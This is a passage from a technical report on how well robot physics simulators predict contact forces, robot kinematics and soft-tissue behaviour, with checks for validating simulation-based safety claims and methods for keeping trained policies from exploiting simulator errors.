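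Damping and more stable stepping methods prevent most explosions of this kind, but the simulated impact can still be wrong. In *CENIC*, Kurtz and Castro (2025) simulated a ball falling onto a table with time steps of 1 and 5 milliseconds. The height curves were similar, but the velocities differed sharply at impact. An engineer who checks a simulation by watching it would probably accept both.

They also simulated a gripper dropping onto the ground while holding a small peg. The peg should have stayed wedged between the fingers. One standard stepping method produced noisy contact forces, but the positions looked right until the peg fell out later in the run. A team that trusted this simulation might reject a grasp that would hold.

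Thin objects are especially prone to simulation errors because they can pass through each other between time steps. Kurtz and Castro had a person steer a robot to drop kitchen utensils into a bin and tip them onto a wire rack, then replayed the recorded movements in simulation. The simulation showed visible errors with fixed steps of 20, 10 and 2 milliseconds. A 1-millisecond step removed the visible errors, but the simulation then ran at about a fifth of real-time speed. A simulated suture needle or spring clip could pass through other objects in the same way.

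### Softened constraints, friction pyramids and unfinished solutions

Other engines keep the constraints but change them so that the problem has a single solution that the computer can find quickly. They usually drop a term that links friction to the gap. In the simplest version, this makes sliding objects hover at a height of about *h*μ‖*v*ₜ‖, which is 0.1 millimetres for a 2-millisecond step, a friction coefficient of 0.5 and a sliding speed of 100 millimetres per second. In simulation, a robot that finds a hole by dragging a pin across a plate would drag it above the plate, at a height of twice the hole's clearance.

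In this version, the hovering shrinks as the time step gets shorter. Kurtz and Castro point out that in MuJoCo and one of Drake's solvers, the hovering also depends on the damping setting and does not disappear as the steps get shorter.

Softening friction makes held objects creep. In an example from Beker and colleagues, a pen held between two fingers slips downwards however hard the fingers press. The speed depends on the engine's settings. In the formula that Kurtz and Castro use, friction reaches full strength only when the surfaces slide much faster than a chosen threshold speed. A surgical needle that needs half of the available friction to stay up slips at 0.58 times that threshold. With their threshold of 0.1 millimetres per second, it slips about 3.5 millimetres in a minute. With 10 millimetres per second, the default in the biomechanics simulator Simbody, it slips almost 6 millimetres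 every second. A policy trained with a needle that slips like this may learn to keep re-gripping it.

Some engines replace the friction cone with a pyramid, usually four-sided, because flat faces are easier to compute with. Friction then depends on direction. With μ at 0.5 and a squeeze of 10 newtons, a simulated fingertip can resist 5 newtons along the pyramid's main axes but 7.1 newtons along its diagonals. A grasp can therefore hold in simulation but fail in reality when the load pulls diagonally. Le Lidec and colleagues also showed that a simulated cube veers off the straight line it should follow, and a peg that a robot slides across a plate to find a hole would do the same.

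Finally, an engine may stop before it has solved for the contact forces. A common method, projected Gauss-Seidel, corrects one contact at a time and sweeps through all of them repeatedly until the forces settle or it reaches a limit on the number of sweeps. It converges slowly when a heavy body presses on a light one. Le Lidec and colleagues simulated a one-tonne cube resting on a one-gram cube, and the methods that treat contacts one by one reached their limit with solutions that still violated the contact laws. A heavy arm pressing on a small connector is a milder case of the same problem.

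A simulator can compute the wrong contact forces even when it predicts the motion correctly. When a box rests on four corners, many combinations of corner forces give the same motion, and the solver's method determines which combination it returns. In tests by Le Lidec and colleagues, some solvers added sideways forces that stretched a stationary cube. These forces cancelled, so the cube didn't move, but a simulated sensor at one corner would have registered them. Anyone using simulation to show that a fingertip stays below a force limit should check for this error.

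### Tossed cubes and a jumping robot

These errors are easy to demonstrate on a computer, but how much they matter in practice depends on how far simulated impacts differ from real ones. Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021), in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, measured the difference for Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet, which began in computer graphics. Their main data were 550 recorded tosses of a 10-centimetre acrylic cube onto a wooden table. They started each simulation from the real cube's recorded position and velocity and used 1,480 steps per simulated second. Shorter steps did not improve the predictions.

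The researchers adjusted only friction, stiffness and damping, using an optimization program to search for the values that gave each engine the smallest average error in position and rotation over the tosses. They described no tosses held back for testing, so these are calibration results rather than a validation.

| | Drake | MuJoCo | Bullet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average position error, as a share of cube width | 13.5% | 25.1% | 14.9% |
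| Average rotation error | 16.5° | 21.7° | 16.5° |
| Fitted friction coefficient (0.18 in a tilt test) | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

The errors are modest for a tumbling cube, and Acosta and colleagues concluded that the engines captured most of the motion. The friction values are less reassuring, because Drake and Bullet matched the tosses almost equally well even though one needed about half the measured friction and the other twice as much. The fitted values evidently compensated for other errors in each contact model, much as the doubled friction hid the missing bends in the guidewire example.

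All three engines simulated impacts with little bounce better than elastic ones. In Drake and Bullet, the cube bounced too little, and occasionally it slid along the table when the real one bounced and settled on a different face. The cube bounced more in MuJoCo, but its impacts were too soft, with longer contact, lower peak forces and deeper overlap between cube and table. The researchers could correct this for individual tosses but found no setting that improved average accuracy. All three engines failed on some of the same tosses. No single property cleanly separated these from the rest, but they often involved an edge or corner striking the table with friction, a kind of contact that is also common when inserting a part.

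The second test used 22 jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot. Acosta and colleagues fed the measured motor torques into Drake and MuJoCo and compared the simulated and real motion over 50 milliseconds around each landing. They left out Bullet because it did not model the inertia of motors and gearboxes, which matters a lot in this robot. Both engines reproduced the vertical speed of the pelvis well. Their errors were largest when Cassie landed on the backs of its feet, because the simulated robot twisted more than the real one. The likely reason is that the simulated feet touched the ground only at points, and so lacked the resistance to twisting that a real foot gets from touching over a patch. A gripper that pinches a flat part between soft pads relies on the same resistance.

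A wide range of settings fitted the data about equally well, and Acosta and colleagues took this to mean that engineers do not need to measure contact parameters extensively. That is reasonable if only the path matters, but risky when making claims about force. In the undamped impact above, the exact peak force is *v*√(*km*). Making the stop four times stiffer doubles the peak force and leaves the rebound speed unchanged. Two settings can therefore produce almost the same path while the predicted force on a bone or a worker's hand is twice as high with one as with the other.

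### Comparisons between engines

Comparisons between engines are cheaper than experiments and can cover many more conditions. In *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics*, Erez, Tassa and Todorov ran each of five engines with a step of 1/64 of a millisecond as a reference, then measured how far the same engine drifted from it with steps of up to 32 milliseconds. They compared only short stretches of motion because small differences naturally grow over time and would have affected the result. MuJoCo did best on the robotics tests, and the game engines did best on a pile of falling capsules. The researchers acknowledged that they had developed MuJoCo. Their test measures only numerical error, so an engine with the wrong friction law can still score well.

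Chung and Pollard (2016), in *Predictable behavior during contact simulation*, tested Bullet, MuJoCo, DART and ODE on a problem with a known answer. A cube rolls down a slope, and in theory each impact leaves it with a quarter of its rotation speed. They tuned the engines to match the theory on 31 slopes, from 0 to 30 degrees. A steeper slope should never produce fewer rolls, but in Bullet the cube lost most of its spin after the first impact at 26 degrees, and in ODE it rolled twice at 21 degrees when it should have rolled once. A robot could therefore pass tests at 25 and 27 degrees while a failure at 26 degrees went unnoticed.

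MuJoCo gave the best overall match on the slopes but did poorly with the same settings in a more complex scene. ODE and DART were the most predictable there, although neither had come close to the theoretical answer on the slopes. Chung and Pollard suggested that accuracy and predictability may trade off. At the least, their results show that settings tuned on a simple case may not carry over to a more complex one.

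For their survey, Le Lidec and colleagues rebuilt the main solvers in one program so that they could compare the contact models separately from the engines. They then simulated a four-legged robot to see whether the differences affected a complete task. The choice of model hardly changed the robot's speed on flat ground with a friction coefficient of 0.9, but changed it considerably on bumpy ground with a coefficient of 0.3, where the feet slipped. So agreement between engines on an easy task is weak evidence that they will agree on a harder one. None of the surveyed methods was accurate, robust and fast at once.

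### What has changed in the engines

The older rankings no longer apply to the software engineers use. Isaac Gym was quite inaccurate on the cube data in 2021, when users could not adjust its contact softness. Drake now uses a different solver from the one in the cube study. Beker and colleagues describe the current engines roughly as follows, with the caution that every developer customizes the methods.

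| Engine | Main simplification | Errors to look for |
|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo and its graphics-processor versions | Softened constraints | Overlap, hovering, creep |
| Drake's convex solver | Softened constraints | Overlap, hovering, creep |
| PhysX, used in Isaac Sim | Friction pyramid, with repeated sweeps | Direction-dependent friction, unfinished forces |
| Kamino | Keeps both contact laws, solved by repeated approximation | Unfinished forces, since nothing guarantees that the solver will converge |

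Kamino is one of the solvers in Newton, an engine that NVIDIA developed with Google DeepMind and Disney Research. Another is a version of MuJoCo. According to Dataconomy, Newton appeared as a beta in September 2025 and has since reached a stable release, version 1.0. Kamino restores the term that the softened models drop. *Kamino* (2026) explains that this prevents friction from making a sliding contact separate or sink.

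Two other features of Newton address weaknesses in the older tests. NVIDIA's *Newton adds contact rich manipulation and locomotion capabilities for industrial robotics* describes collision detection based on signed distance fields, which store the distance from points in space to the nearest surface and can represent the inside of a hole. It also describes hydroelastic contact, which spreads pressure over a patch and so can resist twisting. NVIDIA recommends both for tight-fitting tasks such as inserting connectors. Humanoid.guide's *Newton v1.5.0 adds vectorized joint control for robot simulation* reports further contact changes, including hydroelastic contacts that give the same results on every run. These are sensible improvements, but Newton's headline figures, such as a 475-fold speed-up for manipulation, measure speed rather than accuracy.

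Kurtz and Castro's method for Drake automatically shortens the time step whenever the estimated error exceeds a user-set limit. It also allows separate friction coefficients for starting and continuing to slide. It ran the kitchen scene without visible errors at more than three times real-time speed. The simulated utensils behaved much like the real ones, although their paths did not match exactly. Kurtz and Castro did not compare the simulated contact forces with measurements.

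MuJoCo's softness still shows up in recent tests. Kurtz and Castro dropped a model of the four-legged robot Spot onto the ground with default settings and a 1-millisecond step. It sank by up to 3.1 centimetres in MuJoCo, compared with 6.4 millimetres in their own solver at the same step. *A Unified Complementarity-based Approach for Rigid-Body Manipulation and Motion Prediction* (2026) compared MuJoCo with a new simulator on a small sphere pushing a block. Their results agreed while the block stuck, but in MuJoCo the contact force fluctuated during sliding, and after an oblique impact the block repeatedly sank into the ground and gained energy. Both comparisons come from developers of rival methods and include no measurements of real impacts, so they are more useful for deciding what to check than for choosing an engine.

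Better solvers also do not fix errors in the geometry. Beker and colleagues cite a comparison of eight methods for placing contact points, none of which was right in every test. The software may not warn the user either. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) found that the contact sensor in Isaac Lab reports force, duration and an average contact point but no measure of contact quality, so the user has to record the depth of overlap separately.

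### A procedure for one robot and one task

An engineer can check a physics engine in stages, from least to most expensive, starting with tests that need no hardware. At each stage, the results to compare are those in the safety claim, such as the peak force or whether the grasp holds.

| Check | Failures it can detect | Failures it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the time step | Late contact, objects passing through each other, energy gained in impacts, hovering that depends on the step | Wrong stiffness or friction, creep, missing physics |
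| Change the solver or engine | Unfinished forces, friction that depends on direction, errors specific to one contact model | Errors that both engines share, including a wrong shape or mass |
| Compare with measured impacts | Wrong bounce, friction or force, and missing physics, in the conditions tested | Failures in other conditions |

Testers should keep halving the time step until the change in the result is small compared with the safety margin. In the impact table, going from 5 to 2.5 milliseconds halves the peak force, while the next halving changes it by only 8%. The robot's control rate and the contact settings should stay fixed so that the test measures only the effect of the time step. In MuJoCo, one setting that controls contact stiffness should be at least twice the time step, so a shorter step also permits stiffer contact, which testers should try as a separate change.

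**Changing the solver or engine.** The first check is to raise the limit on solver sweeps and see whether the forces change. Pushing the part in several directions then tests for the effects of a friction pyramid. If a second engine is used, it should have a different contact model. *ComFree-Sim* (2026) notes that MJX and MuJoCo Warp both build on MuJoCo, and that Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim both build on PhysX, so agreement within either family is weak evidence of accuracy. Even MuJoCo and Drake's convex solver share a basic simplification. If two engines disagree, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which.

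The third check is to **compare the simulation with measured impacts**. These should resemble the task in speed and materials, and include awkward contacts at edges and corners. Testers should record force as well as motion. The cameras in the cube study took a frame every 6.8 milliseconds, and the example impact with the stop lasts only 7, so cameras at that rate would miss the peak. A force sensor taking several thousand readings per second would capture its shape. Testers should measure friction and stiffness separately where possible, fit the remaining settings to some of the impacts, and then predict the others without further adjustment. If the prediction fails, the two earlier checks help to show whether the cause is numerical error, the contact model or something missing from the simulation.

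## Measuring the robot and the tissue it will touch

A physics engine can solve its equations accurately and still predict the wrong forces if it has the wrong numbers for the robot. It needs the mass of each link, the friction in each joint and the delay of each motor, and wear changes some of these over time. Engineers estimate them by system identification, which means calibrating the model against recordings of the real robot's motion. Simulating tissue also requires parameters, but these are harder to measure and differ from patient to patient.

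### Fitting a simulator to a robot

The engineer begins by choosing which parameters to estimate. In *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification*, Shin, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026) chose 60 for the K1, a humanoid robot, including the friction in 22 joints and the delay before a motor delivers its torque. They left out how the body's mass is distributed because they had only the robot's own sensors and no external motion tracking.

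Next comes excitation, which means moving the robot so that the parameters affect the recorded motion. A joint that never moves gives no information about its friction. A search program then looks for the parameter values that best reproduce the recording:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{t} \big\| f(s_t, a_t; \theta) - s_{t+1} \big\|^2.$$

Here *s* is the recorded state, *a* is the recorded command and *f* is one step of the simulator with parameters θ. The program tries many values of θ and keeps those whose predicted next states are closest to the real ones.

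The last step is validation on held-back recordings, and the choice of recordings matters. *PaletteSim* (2026), which describes a learned simulator, fitted physical parameters to 1.6 seconds of a humanoid's motion and then predicted the next 0.5 seconds. This shows whether the fit holds a little longer, but the robot is still making much the same movement.

### Two errors that cancel

Suppose a motor pushes a 2-kilogram tool carriage along a rail against 3 newtons of friction. The motor needs a force of 2*a* + 3 newtons to give the carriage an acceleration of *a* metres per second squared. Every recording uses an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, which takes 5 newtons. A simulator with a mass of 1 kilogram and 4 newtons of friction also gives 5 newtons, so it fits the recordings perfectly.

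| Movement | Real carriage | Simulated carriage |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 1 m/s² (the recordings) | 5 N | 5 N |
| Accelerate at 3 m/s² | 9 N | 7 N |
| Coast to a stop from 0.3 m/s with the motor off | 30 mm | 11 mm |

An engineer who relied on this simulator would expect the carriage to stop in about a third of the distance it really needs. The simulated carriage is also too light, so the earlier impact formula would give a peak force on a worker's hand that is 29% too low. A run at constant speed would reveal the error, because the motor then has to overcome only friction. Testing the simulator against held-back recordings would not reveal it if all the recordings used the same acceleration.

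Shin and colleagues worked out how such errors spread in a similar system, a mass with damping. If θ is how strongly the mass responds to the command *u*, φ is the damping and *v* is the velocity, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{\theta}] - \theta^{*} = (\hat{\varphi} - \varphi^{*})\,\frac{\sum_t u_t v_t}{\sum_t u_t^2}.$$

Hats mark estimates and stars mark true values. The fraction determines how much of the damping error passes into the estimate of θ. It is large when strong commands and high speeds occur together, and moving the robot harder does not necessarily reduce it. In a simulated test, the researchers compared a sustained push with one that alternated between strong and weak phases. Both fits matched their own recordings to nearly the noise level, but only the fit from the alternating push recovered the true parameters and accurately predicted a recording not used for fitting.

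One method for identifying a robot's parameters searches for commands that make each parameter's effect distinct during at least one stretch of motion. Researchers tested it on a simulated four-legged robot with known parameters. The robot fell 22% of the time under a policy trained with the default values and 0.7% of the time under one trained with the identified values. This result is close to a best case because the "real" robot was also simulated and the model included all of its physics.

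The gains on the physical K1 were much smaller. The overall prediction error on held-back recordings fell by 14%, and the average joint-angle error fell from 1.15 to 1.07 degrees. Recordings of movements that weren't specially designed gave a 12% improvement. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that control of the robot improved only a little. The remaining error may come from parameters they couldn't identify or from physics that the simulator lacks. *Few-Shot Neural Differentiable Simulator* (2026) reports a similar result for contact. Fitting MuJoCo's contact parameters brought the simulator much closer to real trajectories but left a visible difference.

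### Surgical robots that misreport their position

Simulated surgical robots usually reach the commanded position almost exactly, but real ones can miss by several millimetres. Much of the evidence comes from the da Vinci Research Kit, a laboratory system made from retired first-generation da Vinci robots with new controllers. *Caveats on the first-generation da Vinci Research Kit* (Cui, Cartucho and colleagues, 2022) surveys the causes. Cables connect the motors to the joints, and the position sensors sit beside the motors. The software calculates each joint's angle from the motor's position, so it gets the angle wrong when a cable stretches or sticks. Cables also slacken with wear, which makes an old calibration inaccurate. When tissue pushes against the instrument, the shaft bends and can also shift inside the tube that holds it, and the sensors detect neither movement. The survey cites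 differences of up to 1.02 millimetres between the reported and true positions of the tip.

This matters more for a policy that relies on the joint readings than for a surgeon who is watching the instrument and correcting its path. In *Improving the realism of robotic surgery simulation*, Barragan, Ishida and colleagues (2024) distinguished the position the software commands, the position the sensors report and the position the instrument reaches. They moved a research da Vinci through 3,684 small steps, stopping each time to measure the true position with an optical tracker. On a separate test path, the real instrument and its simulated copy were 5.0 millimetres and 3.6 degrees apart on average, and 9.2 millimetres at worst. These figures are higher than the one in the survey partly because they also include the controller's failure to reach the commanded position.

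The researchers then trained two small neural networks to predict the errors and added the predictions to the simulated robot. The average difference fell to 1.3 millimetres and 1.7 degrees, although the largest was still 5.7 millimetres. Barragan and colleagues argue for changing the simulation instead of correcting the robot because a correction has to be right every time, whereas a training simulator only needs errors that are statistically similar to the real ones. That is a good argument for training, but a safety claim about one particular movement requires knowing the error for that movement. The researchers also measured the robot only when it was stationary and touching nothing, so the results don't include bending under load.

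Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Imperfect Kinematics in Surgical Robotics Through Sim-to-Real Visuomotor Learning*, trained a policy to work despite the faulty readings. They first used reinforcement learning in simulation to train a "teacher" policy to follow target paths. The teacher received the robot's true joint positions, and the researchers gradually tightened the position tolerance from 30 centimetres to 1 millimetre. They then pushed the robot's joints off course so that the teacher also learned to recover.

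A "student" policy then learned to imitate the teacher with less reliable information. In each run, every joint reading was wrong by a fixed random amount of up to 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees. An error of 0.05 radians at a pivot 100 millimetres from the instrument's tip shifts the tip's estimated position by 5 millimetres. To compensate, the student also received the positions of five points on the instrument in the camera image. The student controlled the simulated robot while the teacher supplied the correct action for each situation the student reached, including those caused by its own mistakes.

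In simulation, the teacher's average position error was 0.6 millimetres and the student's was 1.2. The researchers then ran the student without further training on a real research da Vinci, which had to pick up a peg lying on its side and place it on a vertical pin. They compared the student with a replay of a recorded movement, which relied on the robot's own position calculations, and shifted the whole task sideways to see whether each method still worked.

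| Sideways shift | −4 cm | −2 cm | 0 | +2 cm | +4 cm | +6 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 15/20 | 17/20 | 18/20 | 19/20 | 15/20 | 11/20 |
| Replayed movement | 0/20 | 20/20 | 20/20 | 20/20 | 0/20 | 0/20 |

The replay worked near the original position because the recorded movement already allowed for the robot's errors there. Further away, the joints were at different angles and the errors changed. Within 2 centimetres of the original position, the replay never failed and the policy failed 6 times in 60, so a team that tested only in that range would have chosen the replay.

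The policy depends heavily on the camera. When the researchers turned the camera by 10 degrees, the policy succeeded in 8 of 20 trials, although its training had included rotations of that size. In a separate test, hiding two of the five points reduced its successes from 9 in 10 to 3 in 10, and blood or tissue could easily hide points during an operation. An operator also has to mark the points by hand at the start. Yan and colleagues note that they tested only one task and that their fixed offsets do not reproduce the robot's more complicated errors. The real trials counted successes but did not measure error, so the simulated error of 1.2 millimetres cannot be compared with a physical one.

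### How simulators represent soft tissue

Besides an accurate model of the robot, a simulation needs a realistic model of the tissue it will touch. The finite element method divides an organ into many small blocks, often tetrahedra. A material law relates the deformation of each block to the forces it exerts, and the software calculates how the whole organ moves. The simplest laws use two numbers, Young's modulus and Poisson's ratio. Young's modulus measures stiffness, so a material with a modulus of 10 kilopascals (kPa) resists a 10% stretch with about 1 kPa of tension. Poisson's ratio describes how much the material narrows as it stretches.

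The parameters of a finite element model have a physical meaning, but the model takes a lot of computing to run. *Leveraging Vision and Kinematics Data to Improve Realism of Biomechanic Soft-tissue Simulation* (Wu, Kazanzides and Unberath, 2020) reports that simulating one minute of contact with a small block took hours, even with a coarse mesh of 13 by 5 by 5 points. Cutting and suturing make real-time use even harder because they change the mesh.

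Many real-time simulators, including NVIDIA's gallbladder module, instead use position-based dynamics, which repeatedly corrects the mesh's points to restore distances and volumes. This method is fast, but its stiffness setting has no fixed physical meaning. *Soft tissue deformation for surgical simulation* (Camara, Mayer and colleagues, 2016) notes that the effective stiffness also depends on the time step and the number of correction passes. More passes make the simulated tissue stiffer at the same setting. If each pass removes 20% of the excess stretch, 41% remains after four passes and 17% after eight.

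A newer version, extended position-based dynamics, reduces this dependence by including the time step in the stiffness calculation. *A real-time virtual liver simulator using position based dynamics with compliant constraints* (Guo, Kou and colleagues, 2025) used it to simulate a liver in real time, with settings based on Young's modulus and Poisson's ratio. But when *Contact-Stable Deformable Tissue Simulation Using Implicit Integration and Live-Pose Grasp Constraints* (Oh, Yee and colleagues, 2026) tried the method on rabbit organs modelled with blocks about 1.6 millimetres across, the simulation became unstable, and points in the mesh reached the software's speed limit of 20 metres per second in the first frame. A different solver kept the organs stable but ran at about a tenth of real-time speed, even without the robot arms in the simulation.

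The same researchers found that mesh size can also distort stiffness in finite-element models. When the software automatically set a coarse mesh, the simulated appendix could not drape over the instrument's jaws, no matter how soft the researchers made the material.

### Simulated tissue compared with measurements

Three of these teams compared their simulated tissue with a real object:

| Study | Object | Typical error | Source of the stiffness |
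|---|---|---|---|
| Camara and colleagues | Pig kidney, pressed by up to 12.4 mm | 1.4–1.6 mm | Fitted to the same scans |
| Wu and colleagues | Soft plastic block, probed by a research da Vinci | 5.1 and 5.5 mm | Fitted to a different recording |
| Oh and colleagues | Rabbit appendix, lifted by a surgeon | 11.8 mm | Published values |

The kidney result looks best, but it shows only how well the model fits after calibration. Camara and colleagues placed 45 glass beads in the kidney, located them by CT while a probe pressed on it, and chose the stiffness that minimized the error in the beads' positions. Even with that stiffness, the error grew roughly in proportion to how deeply the probe pressed, and the largest error for any bead was 5.3 millimetres.

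The appendix was a harder test because the surgeon moved the grasped point by 11 to 38 millimetres. Oh and colleagues compared the simulation with two simple predictions. Assuming that the appendix did not move gave an error of 14.2 millimetres, only slightly worse than the simulation. Assuming that it moved rigidly with the instrument gave 5.9 millimetres, half the simulation's error. The researchers suspect that they misjudged how the far end of the appendix was attached and supported, which the camera could not see. They do not claim that their simulator behaves like living tissue.

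Errors can also be larger inside an organ than on its surface. *Locally rigid, vessel-based registration for laparoscopic liver surgery* cites one finite-element study with errors of 4 millimetres at the liver's surface and 10 millimetres at structures inside it. A surgeon trying to avoid a vessel inside the liver would rely on the less accurate part of the model.

Matching the shape also gives little information about stiffness. In the plastic block, changing Young's modulus by a factor of 100 moved the average error only from 5.5 to 5.2 millimetres. In the appendix, a 32-fold change moved it from 12.3 to 11.6 millimetres. This is expected when an instrument moves the tissue by a set distance. If you press 5 millimetres into a uniform block, a soft block and a stiff one can take nearly the same shape, but the stiff one pushes back harder. For a simple column 50 millimetres tall with a cross-section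 of 1 square centimetre, the force needed is 0.05 newtons at 5 kPa and 0.5 newtons at 50 kPa.

All three studies in the table compared only positions and, as with rigid impacts, a good match in position does not support a claim about force. *Evaluation of Direct Haptic 4D Volume Rendering of Partially Segmented Data* (Mastmeyer, Fortmeier and Handels, 2017) did report force errors for a simulator of needle insertion into the liver, typically 0.12 newtons and at most 1.6 newtons. But it compared the simulator with another simulation based on fully hand-labelled scans, so the figures exclude any error that both simulations share. To validate a force limit, a team needs to record force and displacement together on real tissue.

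Tissue simulators can also leave out the most important failures. In the rabbit model, friction alone did not hold the appendix in any of the 15 attempts, so Oh and colleagues attached the tissue to the jaws in software. The attached tissue cannot slip out or tear, so a policy tested there could pull much too hard and still complete the task.

### Differences between organs and patients

A simulator tuned on one specimen may poorly represent the next patient's tissue. *Recent advances in microsystem approaches for mechanical characterization of soft biological tissues* gives typical stiffnesses of 1–3 kPa for the brain, 4–8 kPa for the kidney, about 6.5 kPa for a healthy liver and about 20 kPa for the spleen. Inflammation and scarring can raise the liver's stiffness above 40 kPa.

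People with the same condition differ too. *Liver stiffness measured by MR elastography in children and adults* reports values from 2.1 to 7.4 kPa among patients with the same type of circulation after heart surgery. In *Evaluation of Spleen Stiffness in Young Healthy Volunteers Using Magnetic Resonance Elastography*, spleen stiffness ranged from 3.9 to 7.2 kPa, far below the 20 kPa quoted above. Part of that difference is probably due to reporting a different quantity. Magnetic resonance elastography, which measures stiffness from vibrations passing through the body, usually reports shear stiffness, which for soft tissue is about a third of Young's modulus. Entering one in place of the other makes the simulated organ about three times too soft or too stiff.

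A single stiffness value may not describe even one organ. *Effect of renal perfusion and structural heterogeneity on shear wave elastography* reports about 16 kPa in the outer layer of the middle of rabbit kidneys and 4.5 kPa at the lower end. Stiffness also changes after death. In *Detection of liver and spleen stiffness in rats with portal hypertension*, the spleens of diseased rats averaged 14.5 kPa while the animals were alive and 10.9 kPa after they died. Simulator developers often have only animal or post-mortem measurements, and *The use of spleen biomechanics in forensic pathology* notes that few studies of the spleen after death have used human tissue.

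The consequences depend on how the robot moves. Suppose engineers tune a simulator to a healthy 6.5 kPa liver, where pressing to a certain depth takes 0.3 newtons. If force rises in proportion to stiffness, pressing to the same depth in a scarred 40 kPa liver takes about 1.8 newtons, so a robot that moves a set distance would apply about six times the expected force. A robot that pushes until it reaches a set force would instead push about six times too deep into the healthy liver if its developers had tuned it on the scarred one.

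Damage thresholds also vary and depend on the instrument. In *Measurement of the Physical Properties during Laparoscopic Surgery Performed on Pigs*, a kidney ruptured when a surgeon pushed it with the tip of closed forceps at 4.5 newtons. *Impact of haptic feedback on applied intracorporeal forces* cites earlier tests in which toothed or similarly rough graspers usually damaged gallbladder tissue when the pull exceeded 23.3 ± 8.2 newtons. If 8.2 is the standard deviation and the thresholds follow a bell curve, about one specimen in six would be damaged below 15 newtons. A simulator that used the average as its limit would therefore treat many harmful pulls as safe.

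Pressure is often a better measure than force because it takes the contact area into account. *How Safe Are the Laparoscopic and Robotic Graspers?* cites a study that used a damage limit of 240 kPa for liver. If the force is spread evenly, liver reaches that limit at 12 newtons over 50 square millimetres, but at only 1.2 newtons over 5. Real jaws concentrate pressure at their edges, so damage could occur at even lower forces.

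It is also unclear how much it matters how long a grasp lasts. Barrie, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *An in vivo analysis of safe laparoscopic grasping thresholds for colorectal surgery*, gripped pig colon with 10 to 70 newtons for 5 to 60 seconds and measured load as force accumulated over time. The liver study found no link between the duration of a grasp and damage. Until researchers settle this, a cautious test would limit both peak pressure and duration.

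Engineers can run the simulator across the plausible range of tissue stiffness and report the worst result as well as the average. They should vary the damage threshold separately, since stiffer tissue is not necessarily harder to damage. For some organs, a scan before the operation could narrow the stiffness range for a particular patient.

### Moving parameters to another engine

*Too Much of a Good Thing* (Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that parameters identified in one simulator may not transfer exactly to another, because solvers differ. A team that has spent months tuning one simulator may then find it impractical to switch, a problem the paper calls "simulator lock-in". This is a position paper based on work with a humanoid robot, and it does not measure how much accuracy a team loses by switching.

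The argument is convincing for parameters that compensate for an engine's own errors. For example, the friction values fitted in the cube-tossing study differed more than threefold between Drake and Bullet, so a value fitted for one engine would not suit the other. Position-based tissue models have the same problem even within one program, because changing the number of correction passes changes the tissue's stiffness.

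The case for engine-specific values is weaker for quantities that engineers can measure directly. A two-kilogram link should weigh two kilograms in every engine. *Around the World* (2026) describes a 270-gram walking robot whose developers used one fitted motor model in MuJoCo, Isaac Gym and Isaac Lab. They had a serious failure in Isaac Gym when they commanded motor torques directly. The robot's lower leg parts weigh only about a gram, and Isaac Gym held each torque across several solver iterations, which affected contact differently than in MuJoCo. The team avoided the problem by commanding joint positions in Isaac Gym instead.

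Before switching simulation engines, a team can replay its held-back recordings in the new engine without changing the fitted values. If the predictions get worse, the team should refit the friction, contact and tissue settings while keeping the directly measured quantities fixed. This check is also worth repeating after a change to the time step, mesh or software version.

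## Training without teaching the robot the simulator's mistakes

Careful measurement reduces a simulator's errors but does not remove them, and the errors that carry over into a trained policy are mostly ones that make its movements score better than they should. Reinforcement learning searches for whatever scores highest, so it reinforces movements that score too high because of a simulation error. The policy also learns to avoid movements that score too low, which may rule out a good technique but is less likely to hurt anyone.

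In the notation of the performance gap, a policy's simulated score is its real score plus an error:

$$J_{\mathcal{M}_s}(\pi) = J_{\mathcal{M}_r}(\pi) + e(\pi).$$

Training maximizes the simulated score, which a simulator error in the policy's favor can raise as much as a real improvement can. Suppose an engineer has many candidate policies that all succeed 70% of the time in reality, and the simulator's estimates scatter around that figure with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The best of 10 candidates will score about 78% in simulation and the best of 1,000 about 86%, though neither is better than the rest. Real training can overestimate performance even more than this random selection does, because it adjusts the policy step by step towards higher simulated scores and so can move towards the policies that the simulator overrates most.

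A simulator can be accurate on average and still be bad for training, because a policy that exploits an error in a rare situation may spend most of its time in that situation. Policies also fail on hardware for other reasons, such as a badly calibrated camera, so a drop in performance does not prove that the policy was exploiting a simulator error.

Choosing among trained policies by their simulated scores carries the same risk. Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Ant*, trained 2,304 walking policies for a four-legged robot in simulation and ran ten of them on the real one. All ten walked in the right direction, but the fastest in simulation came sixth on the real robot. Chance may explain part of the change in ranking, because each policy ran for only ten minutes and the robot's cable sometimes caught its legs.

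### Parts that pass through each other

A policy trained on simulated factory assembly can exploit the simulator's errors. Simulated parts can overlap, so a misaligned peg can slide down through the wall of its hole. The policy is still rewarded, and training makes the same misaligned approach more likely.

Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *IndustReal*, dealt with this by making overlap expensive. They trained policies to insert pegs 8 to 16 millimetres across into holes with 0.5 to 0.6 millimetres of clearance. For each simulated attempt, their software placed 1,000 points on and inside the peg, found those that had ended up inside the socket's material and recorded the greatest depth, *d*. It then adjusted the attempt's total reward, *G*:

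$$G_{\text{adjusted}} = G\left(1 - \tanh\frac{d}{\varepsilon_d}\right) \quad \text{if } d \le 1 \text{ mm}.$$

If the overlap exceeded 1 millimetre, the software left the attempt out of training. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, and the constant ε_d determines how quickly the discount grows. If ε_d were 1 millimetre, an attempt with 0.1 millimetres of overlap would keep 90% of its reward, one with 0.5 would keep 54%, and one with 0.9 would keep 28%.

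Both parts of the rule were necessary. Policies trained with only the cut-off, only the discount or neither succeeded less than 40% of the time in simulation. Those trained with both succeeded 84.9% to 87.6% of the time, depending on how much overlap the researchers allowed when counting successes. The 1-millimetre cut-off is a loose filter on its own because it is nearly twice the clearance. The formula also works as intended only when the rewards are positive, because shrinking a negative total makes a bad attempt look better.

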